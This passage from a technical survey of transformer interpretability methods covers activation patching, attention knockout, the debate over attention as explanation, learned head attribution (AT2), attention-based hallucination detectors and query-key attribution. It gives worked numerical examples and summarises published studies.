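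Patching the starting day at its own position stopped working after layer 17. Feucht and colleagues inferred, without looking at an attention pattern, that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. They couldn't tell from this which of the layer's 32 heads copies it, or whether several do.

They didn't need to know, because they were asking how the model adds. They used an optimization method to search the last token's state for a small set of directions that hold the starting day. Just before layer 18's feed-forward block, swapping eight directions was enough to change the day in 98.7 per cent of test pairs. They also patched states between different kinds of problem. August is the eighth month, and moving the relevant part of the state from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem made the model answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. This kind of patch produced the expected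 sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model apparently adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February.

This example strongly supports the view that states are enough, since attention patterns would have shown little about how the model adds. However, finding the eight directions required gradients through the whole model, which goes beyond reading and overwriting states.

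Patching has limits even for questions that suit it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* repeats a warning from Heimersheim and Nanda that a patch shows a contribution under one particular set-up and doesn't explain the whole algorithm. Results can also depend on what else the researcher restores. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces how a model compares numbers, and reports that restoring one head's output in an otherwise corrupted stream had almost no effect until the researchers also restored the previous layer's state. Later in the same model, patching whole states at the last token pointed clearly to layer 20, where recovery rose most, from 0.09 to 0.55, but they had to patch that layer's heads one by one to learn more.

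### How strongly one position influences another

Patching replaces all or a large part of a state. Small changes measure more finely how much one position depends on another. Let J_ij be the matrix that converts a small change in the state at position j into the change in what an attention block writes at a later position i. We can derive J_ij from the earlier formulas for a head's output, o_i = sum over k ≤ i of A_ik W x_k, and its scores, s_ij = x_i^T M x_j.

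If we ignore normalization, a small change d in x_j affects o_i in two ways. One is through the content at position j, which changes the head's output by A_ij W d when the share A_ij stays fixed.

The other is through routing. The change in x_j alters the score s_ij by (M^T x_i)^T d. When one score in a row rises by a small amount δ, the softmax raises that position's share by A_ij (1 − A_ij) δ and lowers every other share A_ik by A_ik A_ij δ. Multiplying these changes by the vectors W x_k and adding them up gives

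A_ij W (x_j − xbar_i) δ

where xbar_i = sum over k of A_ik x_k is the attention-weighted mean of the states. In other words, the output moves towards what the head reads at position j and away from the average of what it reads everywhere. Adding the two effects, and then adding up all the heads, gives

J_ij = sum over heads of A_ij W [I + (x_j − xbar_i)(M^T x_i)^T]

Here I is the identity matrix, and each head has its own A, W, M and xbar.

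The earlier example shows both effects. Take the head with M = diag(2,0) and W equal to the identity, and let the third token read from the first. The shares are 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, so xbar_3 is (0.94, 0.53), and M^T x_3 is (2,0). The formula gives

| Small increase ε in the first token's state | Change in the third token's first coordinate | Change in its second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| In the first coordinate | 0.53ε | −0.50ε |
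| In the second coordinate | 0 | 0.47ε |

The −0.50 comes entirely from routing. Raising the first token's first coordinate increases the attention to that token and so reduces the attention to the other two, whose second coordinates are both 1. An analysis that treated the attention pattern as fixed would miss this effect.

A researcher who can change the states can measure J_ij without knowing A, M or W. They add a small vector to the state at position j just before the layer, run the model, and subtract the original state at position i from the new one. Each run gives one column of J_ij for every later position i. In the example, raising the first coordinate by 0.01 and dividing the resulting change by 0.01 gives 0.53 and −0.50, which matches the formula.

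The changes need to be small. When the earlier experiment overwrote the first token's state with zeros, the third token's update became (0.79, 0.89), whereas the prediction from J_31 was (0.41, 1.03). But rounding can erase a change that is too small. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models run in, neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Measuring the full matrix also takes a lot of computation, with 2,880 runs for each position j in gpt-oss-120b. If the software returns states only at the end of each layer, the measurement also includes the response of the feed-forward block at position i.

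Every term in the formula for J_ij contains a factor A_ij, so if no head at position i attends to position j, then j has no influence on i through that layer. Attention is exactly zero for positions outside a sliding window. Elsewhere the softmax always gives some attention, and even a small amount can have a noticeable effect if the routing term is large.

The converse doesn't hold. Suppose two heads have the same pattern, which gives position j a share of 0.47, but W is the identity for one head and minus the identity for the other. Their contributions cancel, so J_ij is zero even though both heads attend to position j. J_ij therefore measures influence, which combines each head's pattern with its W and sums over heads. Recovering each head's pattern from such measurements is a separate and harder problem.

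Changing residual-stream states can also isolate one route between two positions. To find out what position i reads from position j in layer 12, a researcher runs the model with a changed state at position j on entering the layer, and saves the state at position i right after the attention block. They then run the model again with position j unchanged, and insert the saved state at position i after the same attention block. Only that state differs from a normal run at that point, so any change in the output must come from what position i read from position j in that layer. This works for any pair of positions, but it measures only the combined effect of all the layer's heads.

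### Cutting a route with attention knockout

Attention knockout stops position i from reading position j in one or more chosen heads by setting the score s_ij to minus infinity before the softmax. The state at position j doesn't change, so other heads and positions can still read it.

Because the shares in a row must still sum to one, the head redistributes the attention it would have given to position j, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes of its own knockouts. Every other share is divided by 1 − A_ij, which changes the head's output by

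[A_ij / (1 − A_ij)] W (xbar_i − x_j)

Knockout therefore does more than subtract what the head read from position j. If what the head reads from j is close to the average of everything it reads, blocking j changes little, however much attention it received. In the example, blocking the third token from reading the first changes the third token's update from (0.94, 0.53) to (0.88, 1.00).

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) made the method well known with another study of factual recall, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", for which the model correctly predicts "Apple". They blocked attention from the last token to the subject in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer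 by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers. Information about which property the prompt asks for therefore reaches the last token first, and information from the subject reaches it later.

Geva and colleagues contrast knockout, which shows where information moves, with causal tracing, which shows where it is located. Meng and colleagues had found that the subject's last token holds crucial information by layer 15, and the knockouts complement this finding by showing when that information reaches the final token.

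*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) applies both methods to Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model reads each option's score from a marker token placed in front of that option. Unlike the models discussed so far, Laya lets tokens attend in both directions. The researchers moved each name to another option's description, so that the two conflicted. The description should decide the answer, but in a sample of 320 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name 66.9 per cent of the time.

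Blocking each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut this to 16.2 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered questions fell only from 90.3 to 90.0 per cent. Blocking the markers from reading the question, the text or the other options made no difference. State patching identified the same location. Restoring the markers' original states from layer 16 on undid the effect of the swap, while restoring those of the descriptions, the question or the text had no effect.

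The patches show that the decision is in the marker's state from about layer 16, and the knockouts show that it depends on reading the name just before. Two other versions of the model, fine-tuned on examples with randomised names, rarely followed the name. But when Khan and colleagues blocked their markers from reading the descriptions, these versions followed the name 56 to 58 per cent of the time. They were still reading the names, but their usual answers didn't show it because the descriptions normally outweighed the names.

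Analysing the heads separately added little here. Disabling any one head changed the result by at most 8.8 percentage points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29 per cent of the summed effect. Isolating routes only by layer would have led to much the same conclusion. However, the evidence comes from synthetic questions and a single small architecture.

In other models, individual heads matter more. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, studied speech recognition systems in which a small trained network converts audio into vectors that an unmodified language model reads like text. With Llama 3.2-3B as the language model, they blocked ten induction heads from reading the speech, and the share of words the system got wrong rose from 3.3–3.6 per cent to 7.1–8.3 per cent. Blocking ten random heads from the same layers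 had no effect. With Gemma 2-2B, blocking ten induction heads raised the error rate from about 4 per cent to between 23 and 54 per cent, depending on the training run. This comparison requires blocking some heads in a layer and sparing others, which residual-only access does not allow.

But the same study shows how knocking out a single head can mislead. Blocking one head in layer 8 of Llama raised the error rate to 45–56 per cent, but when a second head from the same layer was blocked too, the error rate was only 3.8–7.2 per cent. The two heads read the same value vectors and write what they read in nearly opposite directions, so much of their output cancels out. When only one is blocked, the other's uncancelled output disrupts the model. This is close to the example of two heads with opposite W. Measuring J_ij would capture the pair's small combined influence but not the two large contributions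 behind it. Knockout reveals both, but a researcher who blocked only the first head would greatly overestimate how much the model relies on it.

### Blocking whole sentences and messages

Researchers also use knockout on larger pieces of text, where it adds less. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that matter most when a model reasons through a maths problem. They took 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. For each sentence, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

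In one solution, the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposes 20, decides in sentence 12 to check this, and later calculates the correct answer, 19. Two of the largest effects of blocking sentence 12 were on sentence 43, where the model deals with the mismatch between the two answers, and sentence 66, where it explains why 20 was wrong.

To test the method, Bogdan and colleagues compared it with resampling, in which the model repeatedly rewrites the solution from a given sentence onward. Resampling shows how later sentences change when that sentence is different, without requiring access to the model's internals. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling is noisy and also counts effects that pass through intermediate sentences. Still,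 the agreement is weak, and Bogdan and colleagues note that suppressing attention forces the model to process input unlike its training data.

This experiment doesn't require attention patterns, or even access to the model's internals. If no later token can attend to a sentence in any layer, the model's later predictions are the same as if the sentence had been deleted and the other tokens had kept their position numbers. Knockout reveals more than deletion only when it is limited to certain heads, layers or later tokens.

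The method also works only where there is attention to block. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) let copies of a model read each other's answers to a question and measured how far a disagreeing answer shifted the reader's preference. They then compared blocking all attention to the disagreeing messages with replacing those messages with neutral filler text. Blocking removed 132 per cent of the influence in Llama-3.1-8B and 117 per cent in Gemma-4-E4B. Figures above 100 mean that blocking moved the preference further than the filler did.

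In Qwen3.5-9B, the same block removed only 80 per cent. Only 8 of that model's 32 layers use full attention, and the other 24 use linear attention, which has no individual routes to cut. State patching works with both kinds of layer, because every layer reads and writes residual-stream states. Batra and colleagues patched the states at the tokens of a short description of the other copy's track record, to see by which layer later tokens had read the information. At layer 12 of 32, the patch still carried 24 per cent of the description's effect in Qwen, compared with 3 per cent in Llama.

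## The view that attention patterns are a poor guide to influence

Patching and knockout require another run of the model for every position a researcher wants to test. Attention patterns come from a single run, so they would be a convenient substitute if a large share of attention always meant a large influence.

Sceptics argue that a large attention weight often doesn't mean a large influence on the answer. The value-output map may shrink a heavily attended state to almost nothing, and even a large vector won't affect the answer if later layers don't use it or another head cancels it. Attention weights also apply to positions rather than words, and by the middle layers the state at each position contains information from many other tokens. Induction heads depend on such copied information.

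### The 2019 debate and the value-norm correction

The debate over whether attention patterns are a good guide to influence began with simpler models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that it mostly concerned text classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. These classifiers have a single attention mechanism, whereas large transformers have many attention heads in every layer.

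Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared each word's attention with other measures of its importance, including the change in the output after removing the word, and found no consistent correlation. They also shuffled the attention weights, or searched for very different ones, and often got nearly the same prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes both tests and summarises the results as largely negative. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a milder conclusion after changing the weights in trained classifiers. Larger weights tended to matter more, but rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better.

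The best-known reply is Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention shares for one example at a time, separately from the rest of the model, and so hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the altered shares. Jain and Wallace also hadn't measured how much attention normally varies between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. But when they trained models to produce different attention, they too found some alternatives that gave similar predictions.

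The pattern a model actually used may still predict what influenced its output, even though different patterns can give the same output. For transformers, later researchers corrected for one known source of error by multiplying each attention share by the length, or norm, of the vector it weights.

Suppose a text has two tokens and the second one is the reader. A head gives 90 per cent of its attention to the first token and 10 per cent to the second. W maps the first token's state to (1,0) and the second's to (0,12), so the head writes

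0.9 × (1,0) + 0.1 × (0,12) = (0.9, 1.2)

The first token receives 90 per cent of the attention, but its contribution has length 0.9, while the second token's has length 1.2. The first token therefore supplies only 43 per cent of the two lengths added together. If we instead measure how far each contribution extends in the direction of their vector sum, the first token's share is 36 per cent.

This problem arises in practice because attention sinks often have small value vectors (the vectors a head carries before its output matrix). In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) note that such a sink has little influence on a head's output even when it receives a lot of attention. A sink with a large value vector, however, can dominate the output.

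Value norms don't measure the effect on the answer either. If later layers use only the first coordinate, the first token in the example produces the whole effect, and the correction makes the estimate worse. Knockout gives yet another result.

| Measure | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the combined length | 43% | 57% |
| Share of the effect if later layers use only the first coordinate | 100% | 0% |
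| Length of the change in the head's output when blocked | 10.8 | 1.2 |

Blocking the first token has the larger effect here mainly because the second token's long vector then gets all the attention. So a researcher has to decide what "influence" means before asking whether attention predicts it. Most recent tests define it as how much the model's answer changes when they remove a piece of the input.

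### Attention is stable across models but predicts removal effects weakly

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested attention in this way while studying whether an open model can explain a closed one. They used eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main dataset was BoolQ, which asks true-or-false questions about a passage. For each of 3,270 prompts, they removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to the probability of "false".

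They could read attention in only five of the models (four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B). For each sentence, they added up the attention its tokens received from the last position in the prompt. They then combined the heads by averaging over all heads and layers, by taking the maximum, and by rollout, which multiplies the averaged patterns of successive layers to follow attention through the network.

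The table gives median values of r², the squared correlation. A value of 1 means the two quantities have an exact linear relationship, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Comparison | Average | Maximum | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in two open models | 0.904 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| Attention in one model and removal effects in another | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| The same, using only the size of the effects | 0.199 | 0.118 | 0.040 |
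| The same, for sentences in the passage only | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

Models therefore attend to much the same sentences, but attention to a sentence barely predicts whether removing it makes "true" more or less likely. Removal effects in one model predict those in another far better, with a median r² of 0.451.

The figures in the second row are low partly because attention shares are never negative. A sentence that supports "true" and one that supports "false" may receive equal attention, although removing them has opposite effects. Comparing attention with the size of the effect, regardless of direction, is fairer and shows a weak but real relationship. Some of that relationship comes from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect when removed. For sentences in the passage, average attention explains 14 per cent of the variation in the size of the effect,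 or 11 per cent after allowing for the fact that longer sentences receive more attention.

Another concern is that attention comes from one model and the removal effects from another, which could hide a closer match within a single model. Among the open models, the median r² is 0.904 between two models' average attention and 0.005 between one model's attention and another's signed effects. These correlations limit how closely attention and effects can match within one model. For a pair of models with the median values, attention in the model that supplies the effects can explain at most about 14 per cent of the variance in its own signed effects. For the size of the effects, the same reasoning gives a limit of about half, so attention might be considerably more useful within one model than the table suggests.

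A measure based on residual-stream states did better. Chlenski and colleagues recorded how far the final state moved when they removed each sentence. On passage sentences, this distance in one model explained 42.5 per cent of the variation in the size of another model's effects, about three times as much as average attention did. However, measuring it requires running the model again without the sentence.

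The stability of attention is weaker evidence that models work alike than it appears. When Chlenski and colleagues sorted prompts by the Qwen models' confidence, agreement between the models on removal effects rose from 0.27 in the least confident fifth to 0.61 in the most confident. Agreement on attention, measured by rollout, stayed at about 0.96 throughout. Every prompt has the same layout, with instructions first and the question last. This layout explains most of the agreement between models in how far their final states move, and it may also explain most of their agreement on attention. The method used to summarize attention also matters, since rollout is almost uncorrelated with average and maximum attention even in the same models.

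Removing sentences is an imperfect test of their influence. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, although the model used both. A "false" answer in BoolQ often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting a single sentence cannot reveal. Removal can also leave the model with an unusual text. These problems would weaken the correlation with removal effects even for a perfect measure of which sentences the model used.

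### Learning how much each head matters

Cohen-Wang and colleagues based their method, AT2, on the observation that some attention heads are much more useful than others. When they asked Phi-3.5-mini about the shortest field goal in a football report, one head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of the three field goals the model mentioned in its response. Two other heads attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report, but averaging across heads gives all three equal weight.

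AT2 instead gives each head a coefficient. To score a source, which may be a token or a sentence, it computes

score(s) = sum over heads of θ_h a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the attention head h gives to source s, added up over the tokens in s and averaged over the tokens of the statement the researcher wants to explain. The coefficients θ_h may be negative, and they stay the same for every text. Training finds them as follows:

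1. Collect 2,000 prompts together with the model's own responses.
2. For each prompt, choose a random half or so of the source tokens, block the model from attending to them, and record how probable the original response becomes. Repeat this 32 times with different random choices.
3. Add up the scores of the sources left in place each time, and adjust the coefficients so that these totals correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities (on a logit scale, which spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1).

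This takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes through the model. After that, explaining a new response requires only its attention patterns. If the attention kernel hasn't stored them, AT2 recomputes the ones it needs from residual-stream states, and even then takes less than half as long as one forward pass.

The natural comparison is a regression fitted separately to each example. It learns one coefficient for each source by removing many random sets of sources from that example, so it needs at least 32 more forward passes every time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the methods by removing the five highest-scoring sources and measuring how much less likely the response became, and by checking how well the scores ranked the effects of random removals.

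AT2 performed about as well as a regression fitted separately to each example using a substantial number of removals. It beat both average attention and a gradient method in Llama-3.1-8B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and even Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the test task. Coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences.

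In HotpotQA, each question comes with several passages, most of them distractions. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the models' answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by regression with 32 removals.

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions and trained one coefficient per head to predict the effect of hiding regions. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects, compared with 0.40 for average attention and 0.71 for the best gradient-based method. The learned coefficients took 0.024 seconds for every ten tokens of output, compared with 2.6 seconds for that gradient-based method. Random scores had a correlation of 0.31 when it should be close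 to zero, so the absolute values are hard to interpret. The gap between learned and averaged attention was similar in the other three models.

AT2 requires the attention patterns, or the weights to compute them, and a new round of removals for each new model. Its inputs don't include value vectors, so it can't detect when a head writes a large vector for one text and almost nothing for another. It also adds up the scores of separate sources, so it can't represent cases where either of two sources would be enough on its own. Per-example regression has the same problem.

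The classifier's coefficients also don't show which heads the model relies on, since heads with similar patterns can substitute for each other in a prediction. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, trained a classifier on one number per head to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B had answered correctly. Leaving out the 50 heads with the largest coefficients didn't make the classifier worse.

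### How both results can hold

Suppose a model has ten heads and only one of them, a copying head, writes anything that affects the answer. That head gives sentence P 0.30 of its attention and sentence Q 0.05. Each of the other nine gives P 0.02 and Q 0.10. On average, P gets 0.048 and Q gets 0.095, so Q seems about twice as important. A method that had learned to count only the copying head would use 0.30 and 0.05 and correctly rank P first. If the other nine heads behaved the same way in every model, average attention would be very stable across models and still rank the two sentences wrongly.

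Chlenski and colleagues tested the average, the maximum and rollout, none of which learns how much each head matters. AT2 learns its coefficients from the 64,000 removals, so they reflect what each head usually writes and whether later layers use it. An attention pattern records neither of these. AT2's success therefore shows that the patterns of individual heads contain information that averaging discards, but not that a pattern alone measures influence.

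The tests differ in other ways that may also favour AT2. AT2 predicts effects in the same model that its attention weights come from, and negative coefficients let it predict that removing a source will make a response more likely. It also explains generated sentences, which often repeat words from the source, so heads that copy text may attend to the relevant passage. A model that answers only "true" or "false" has much less to copy. Training AT2 on BoolQ would show how much of the gap comes from learning the coefficients and how much from the task.

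### Detecting unsupported answers

Attention can also be useful without identifying the influence of any particular source. Some researchers use it to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the source text doesn't support. Others detect them with probes on residual-stream states, so patterns and states can be compared directly on this task.

Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, made the attention approach popular. For each head, it computes a ratio that compares attention to the prompt with attention to the text the model has already generated, then passes these ratios to a simple classifier. The idea is that a model is more likely to make things up when it attends less to the prompt.

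Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) use a similar signal in *AggTruth*. The simplest version of their detector adds up the attention each head gives to the supplied passage, leaving out the instructions and the question. They compared it with Lookback Lens and with probes on states, using the same model (Llama-2-7B) and data. They trained each detector on one dataset of questions or summaries and tested it on others.

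The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated stretch of text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen accurate one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The state probe uses layer 24, which did best overall of the three layers tested.

| Detector | Trained on questions, tested on other questions | Trained on questions, tested on two sets of summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on other summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on two sets of questions |
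|---|---|---|---|---|
| State probe | 0.717 | 0.625, 0.629 | 0.700 | 0.707, 0.628 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.752 | 0.643, 0.681 | 0.700 | 0.523, 0.521 |
| AggTruth (sum) | 0.723 | 0.670, 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.724, 0.660 |

AggTruth scored higher than this state probe in all six tests, though sometimes by less than one point. On held-out text from the training dataset, however, the state probe scored much higher, at 0.945 against 0.799 for questions and 0.982 against 0.885 for summaries. The probe seems to have learned patterns specific to each dataset, which is easy to do with 4,096 coordinates. Attention to the passage contains fewer such patterns, and its meaning changes less between tasks. But Lookback Lens, which also uses attention, fell almost to chance when trained on summaries and tested on questions.

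*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) found a much larger advantage for states in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe on the best layer scored 0.914 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Attention entropy, which measures how widely the last token spreads its attention, scored 0.603. On HaluEval-QA, which supplies the model with relevant facts, the probe scored 0.998 and attention entropy scored 0.941.

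But the comparison favoured the probe, which learned from labelled examples and could use every coordinate of a state. The attention measure was a single untrained number averaged over heads, and averaging has the same drawback here as in the removal tests. The datasets also supplied the answers, in matched true and false versions, so the probe had to recognise false text that the model had not written, and detecting a model's own mistakes may be harder.

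SinkProbe, the detector Binkowski and colleagues propose, uses more of the pattern. It gives each token a sink score, the average attention the token receives from later tokens, and passes the highest few scores from every head to a classifier. Across four models and seven datasets, it beat six other attention-based detectors, including Lookback Lens, in 23 of 28 cases. Its lead was usually less than 1.5 per cent, often smaller than the variation between repeated tests. These comparisons didn't include a state probe, so they don't show whether attention or states work better.

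Attention sinks help explain why attention-based detectors tend to get similar scores. One of the six detectors uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the attention pattern. Because the entries above the matrix's diagonal are all zero, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each one equals a token's sink score minus the attention the token gives itself, so the detector was measuring sinks indirectly.

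In Llama-3.2-3B, the middle layers that mattered most to SinkProbe were also those where the attention outputs of hallucinated and correct answers differed most in norm. The classifier takes only attention shares as input, but it apparently learned to favour sinks with larger value norms. This is a correlation, and Binkowski and colleagues leave testing whether sinks help cause hallucinations to future experiments.

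In these comparisons, Matys and colleagues and Aiersilan evaluated attention-based and state-based detectors separately, so they did not test whether combining the two would help. Aiersilan describes attention entropy as a complement to a probe, but it did well only on HaluEval-QA, where the probe was already almost perfect. A combination seems more promising when a detector has to work on new tasks, where state probes lost most of their advantage.

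A typical probe takes as input only the state of one token or an average over a few, and a linear probe can't multiply states from two positions as an attention score does. Attention could therefore give a simple detector information it would otherwise miss. A fair test would be to train one detector on both attention patterns and residual-stream states, then compare it with detectors trained on each alone, on a task that none of them was trained on.

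## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Knowing which heads' attention predicts an answer doesn't explain why those heads attended where they did. For some patterns, a short rule about the text reproduces the pattern and so nearly explains it. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tested how often this happens. They recorded every head's patterns on children's stories and had a language model write Python programs that predict a pattern from the text alone. To score a program, they took the smaller and the larger of the predicted and real attention shares at each entry, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. With the best program for each head, the mean score was 69 per cent in GPT-2 small, 74 per cent in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79 per cent in Llama-3B.

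They then replaced the patterns of a quarter of the heads with the programs' output, starting with the heads that fitted best. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 per cent. But many of the heads that are easiest to fit attend mainly to the first token and do little else. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter had been deleted. The programs also describe their heads only loosely. For 99.9 per cent of TinyLlama's heads, a program written for some other head fitted better than the head's own.

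A researcher who has seen enough attention patterns may need little more than the text and the pattern to explain why heads like these attend where they do. Other heads respond to something that isn't visible in either.

### What frozen patterns leave out

Anthropic ran into this problem with attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces a particular output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the graphs out of features in the residual stream. Each active feature is a node, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another. To make the contributions add up, they froze the attention patterns, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment.

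In one example, the prompt has a narrator recall happy visits to Aunt Sally, then breaks off partway through the next sentence, at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude Haiku 3.5 continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". These edges correctly show that the model copied "Sally" from a position it attended to, but they don't explain why it attended there. The calculation already included every attention share, so having the patterns didn't help.

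The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options and skipped the step in which the model picked out 1945. In a third case, the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out because its attention patterns are frozen.

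### Expanding a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part with a method called query-key attribution. It explains a single attention score in three steps:

1. Write both states as sums of features. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the model's states, splits x_i into the sum of a_f u_f over its active features, plus a constant vector (the bias) and a remainder it can't reconstruct (the error). Here u_f is the direction of feature f and a_f is its strength. It splits x_j in the same way, with strengths b_g.
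2. Put both sums into the formula for the score and multiply out:

   x_i^T M x_j = sum over f and g of a_f b_g (u_f^T M u_g) + terms that include a bias or an error

3. Sort the terms by size and read off the largest.

Each term pairs a feature of the reading position with a feature of the position it reads from. If about a hundred features are active at each position, one score has roughly 10,000 terms, so the method is practical only if a few of them dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) computes the coefficients u_f^T M u_g for a head and finds them quite sparse, with one pair much stronger than any other.

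An invented head with two features on each side illustrates the expansion. The features are the two coordinate axes, and M has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.3), so the entries of M are the coefficients. The reading state is (2, 1), so "an aunt's name comes next" has strength 2 and "sadness" has strength 1. The state at "Sally" is (3, 1), so "name of an aunt or uncle" has strength 3 and "first name" has strength 1.

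| Feature of the reading position | With "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | With "first name" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "An aunt's name comes next" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| "Sadness" (1) | 1 × 3 × −0.1 = −0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |

The terms add up to a score of 3.4, and the aunt-related pair supplies most of it.

The share of attention a position gets depends on how its score compares with the scores of the other positions. Suppose the head can read from only one position besides "Sally", and that position's state is (1, 2). It scores 2.3, which is 1.1 less than "Sally", so "Sally" gets 75 per cent of the attention. If the other position also scored 3.4, "Sally" would get only half, although nothing in the table would have changed. Subtracting the other position's terms from those in the table breaks the 1.1 gap into 2.0 for the aunt-related pair and −0.9 for the other three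 together. A term that is equally large at every position would cancel out, however high it ranked.

Kamath and colleagues can list the terms, including negative ones, for any position, but they have to look for the important competing positions by hand. Their expansion also leaves out the rotations that encode position, which aren't in the residual stream. If a story had two aunts, those rotations might determine which one the head reads from.

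The researchers also need to know which heads to examine. For each edge between features in neighbouring layers, they calculate each head's contribution by multiplying its attention share by the effect of its value-output map W on the two features. They use features at every layer because the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers an edge spans.

### What the method found in Claude

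In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the end of the text. The largest terms in their attention scores suggested two overlapping heuristics: attend to any name, and attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only in the score calculations of the heads that contributed most, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

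In the worked example, the same intervention changes the state at "Sally" to (0, 1) only in the score calculation. The score falls from 3.4 to 0.7 and the attention share from 75 to 17 per cent. Overwriting the residual-stream state would be a less specific test, because it would also change what the heads copy and the input to every later block.

It took many heads to produce the effect. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. When they held the patterns of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

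In the earlier half of the induction circuit, heads copy "Aunt" into the state at "Sally". The main terms in those heads' attention scores paired a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a feature for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". So these heads seem to respond to content as well as position, which a previous-token score can't show. When the aunt was called "Mary Sue", the heads that retrieved "Sue" matched independently on the word "Mary" and on the name belonging to an aunt.

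On the multiple-choice question, the heads that chose the answer responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Part of the attention score came from the bias on the reading side, so these heads always attend more to correct answers, and especially when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. When Kamath and colleagues turned the feature down on option B, in some runs while turning it up on A or C, the model's answer changed. They couldn't work out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because the relevant inputs were in the part of the states that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.

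Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and if "red" replaces "yellow" it answers "No". Surprisingly, both answers drew on similar features at the word "banana", but different heads carried them. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the features for the fruit and the colour fit together, and marks the statement as plausible, while another set attends there when they clash and marks it as discordant. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in these heads' queries flipped the answer to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 is 23.

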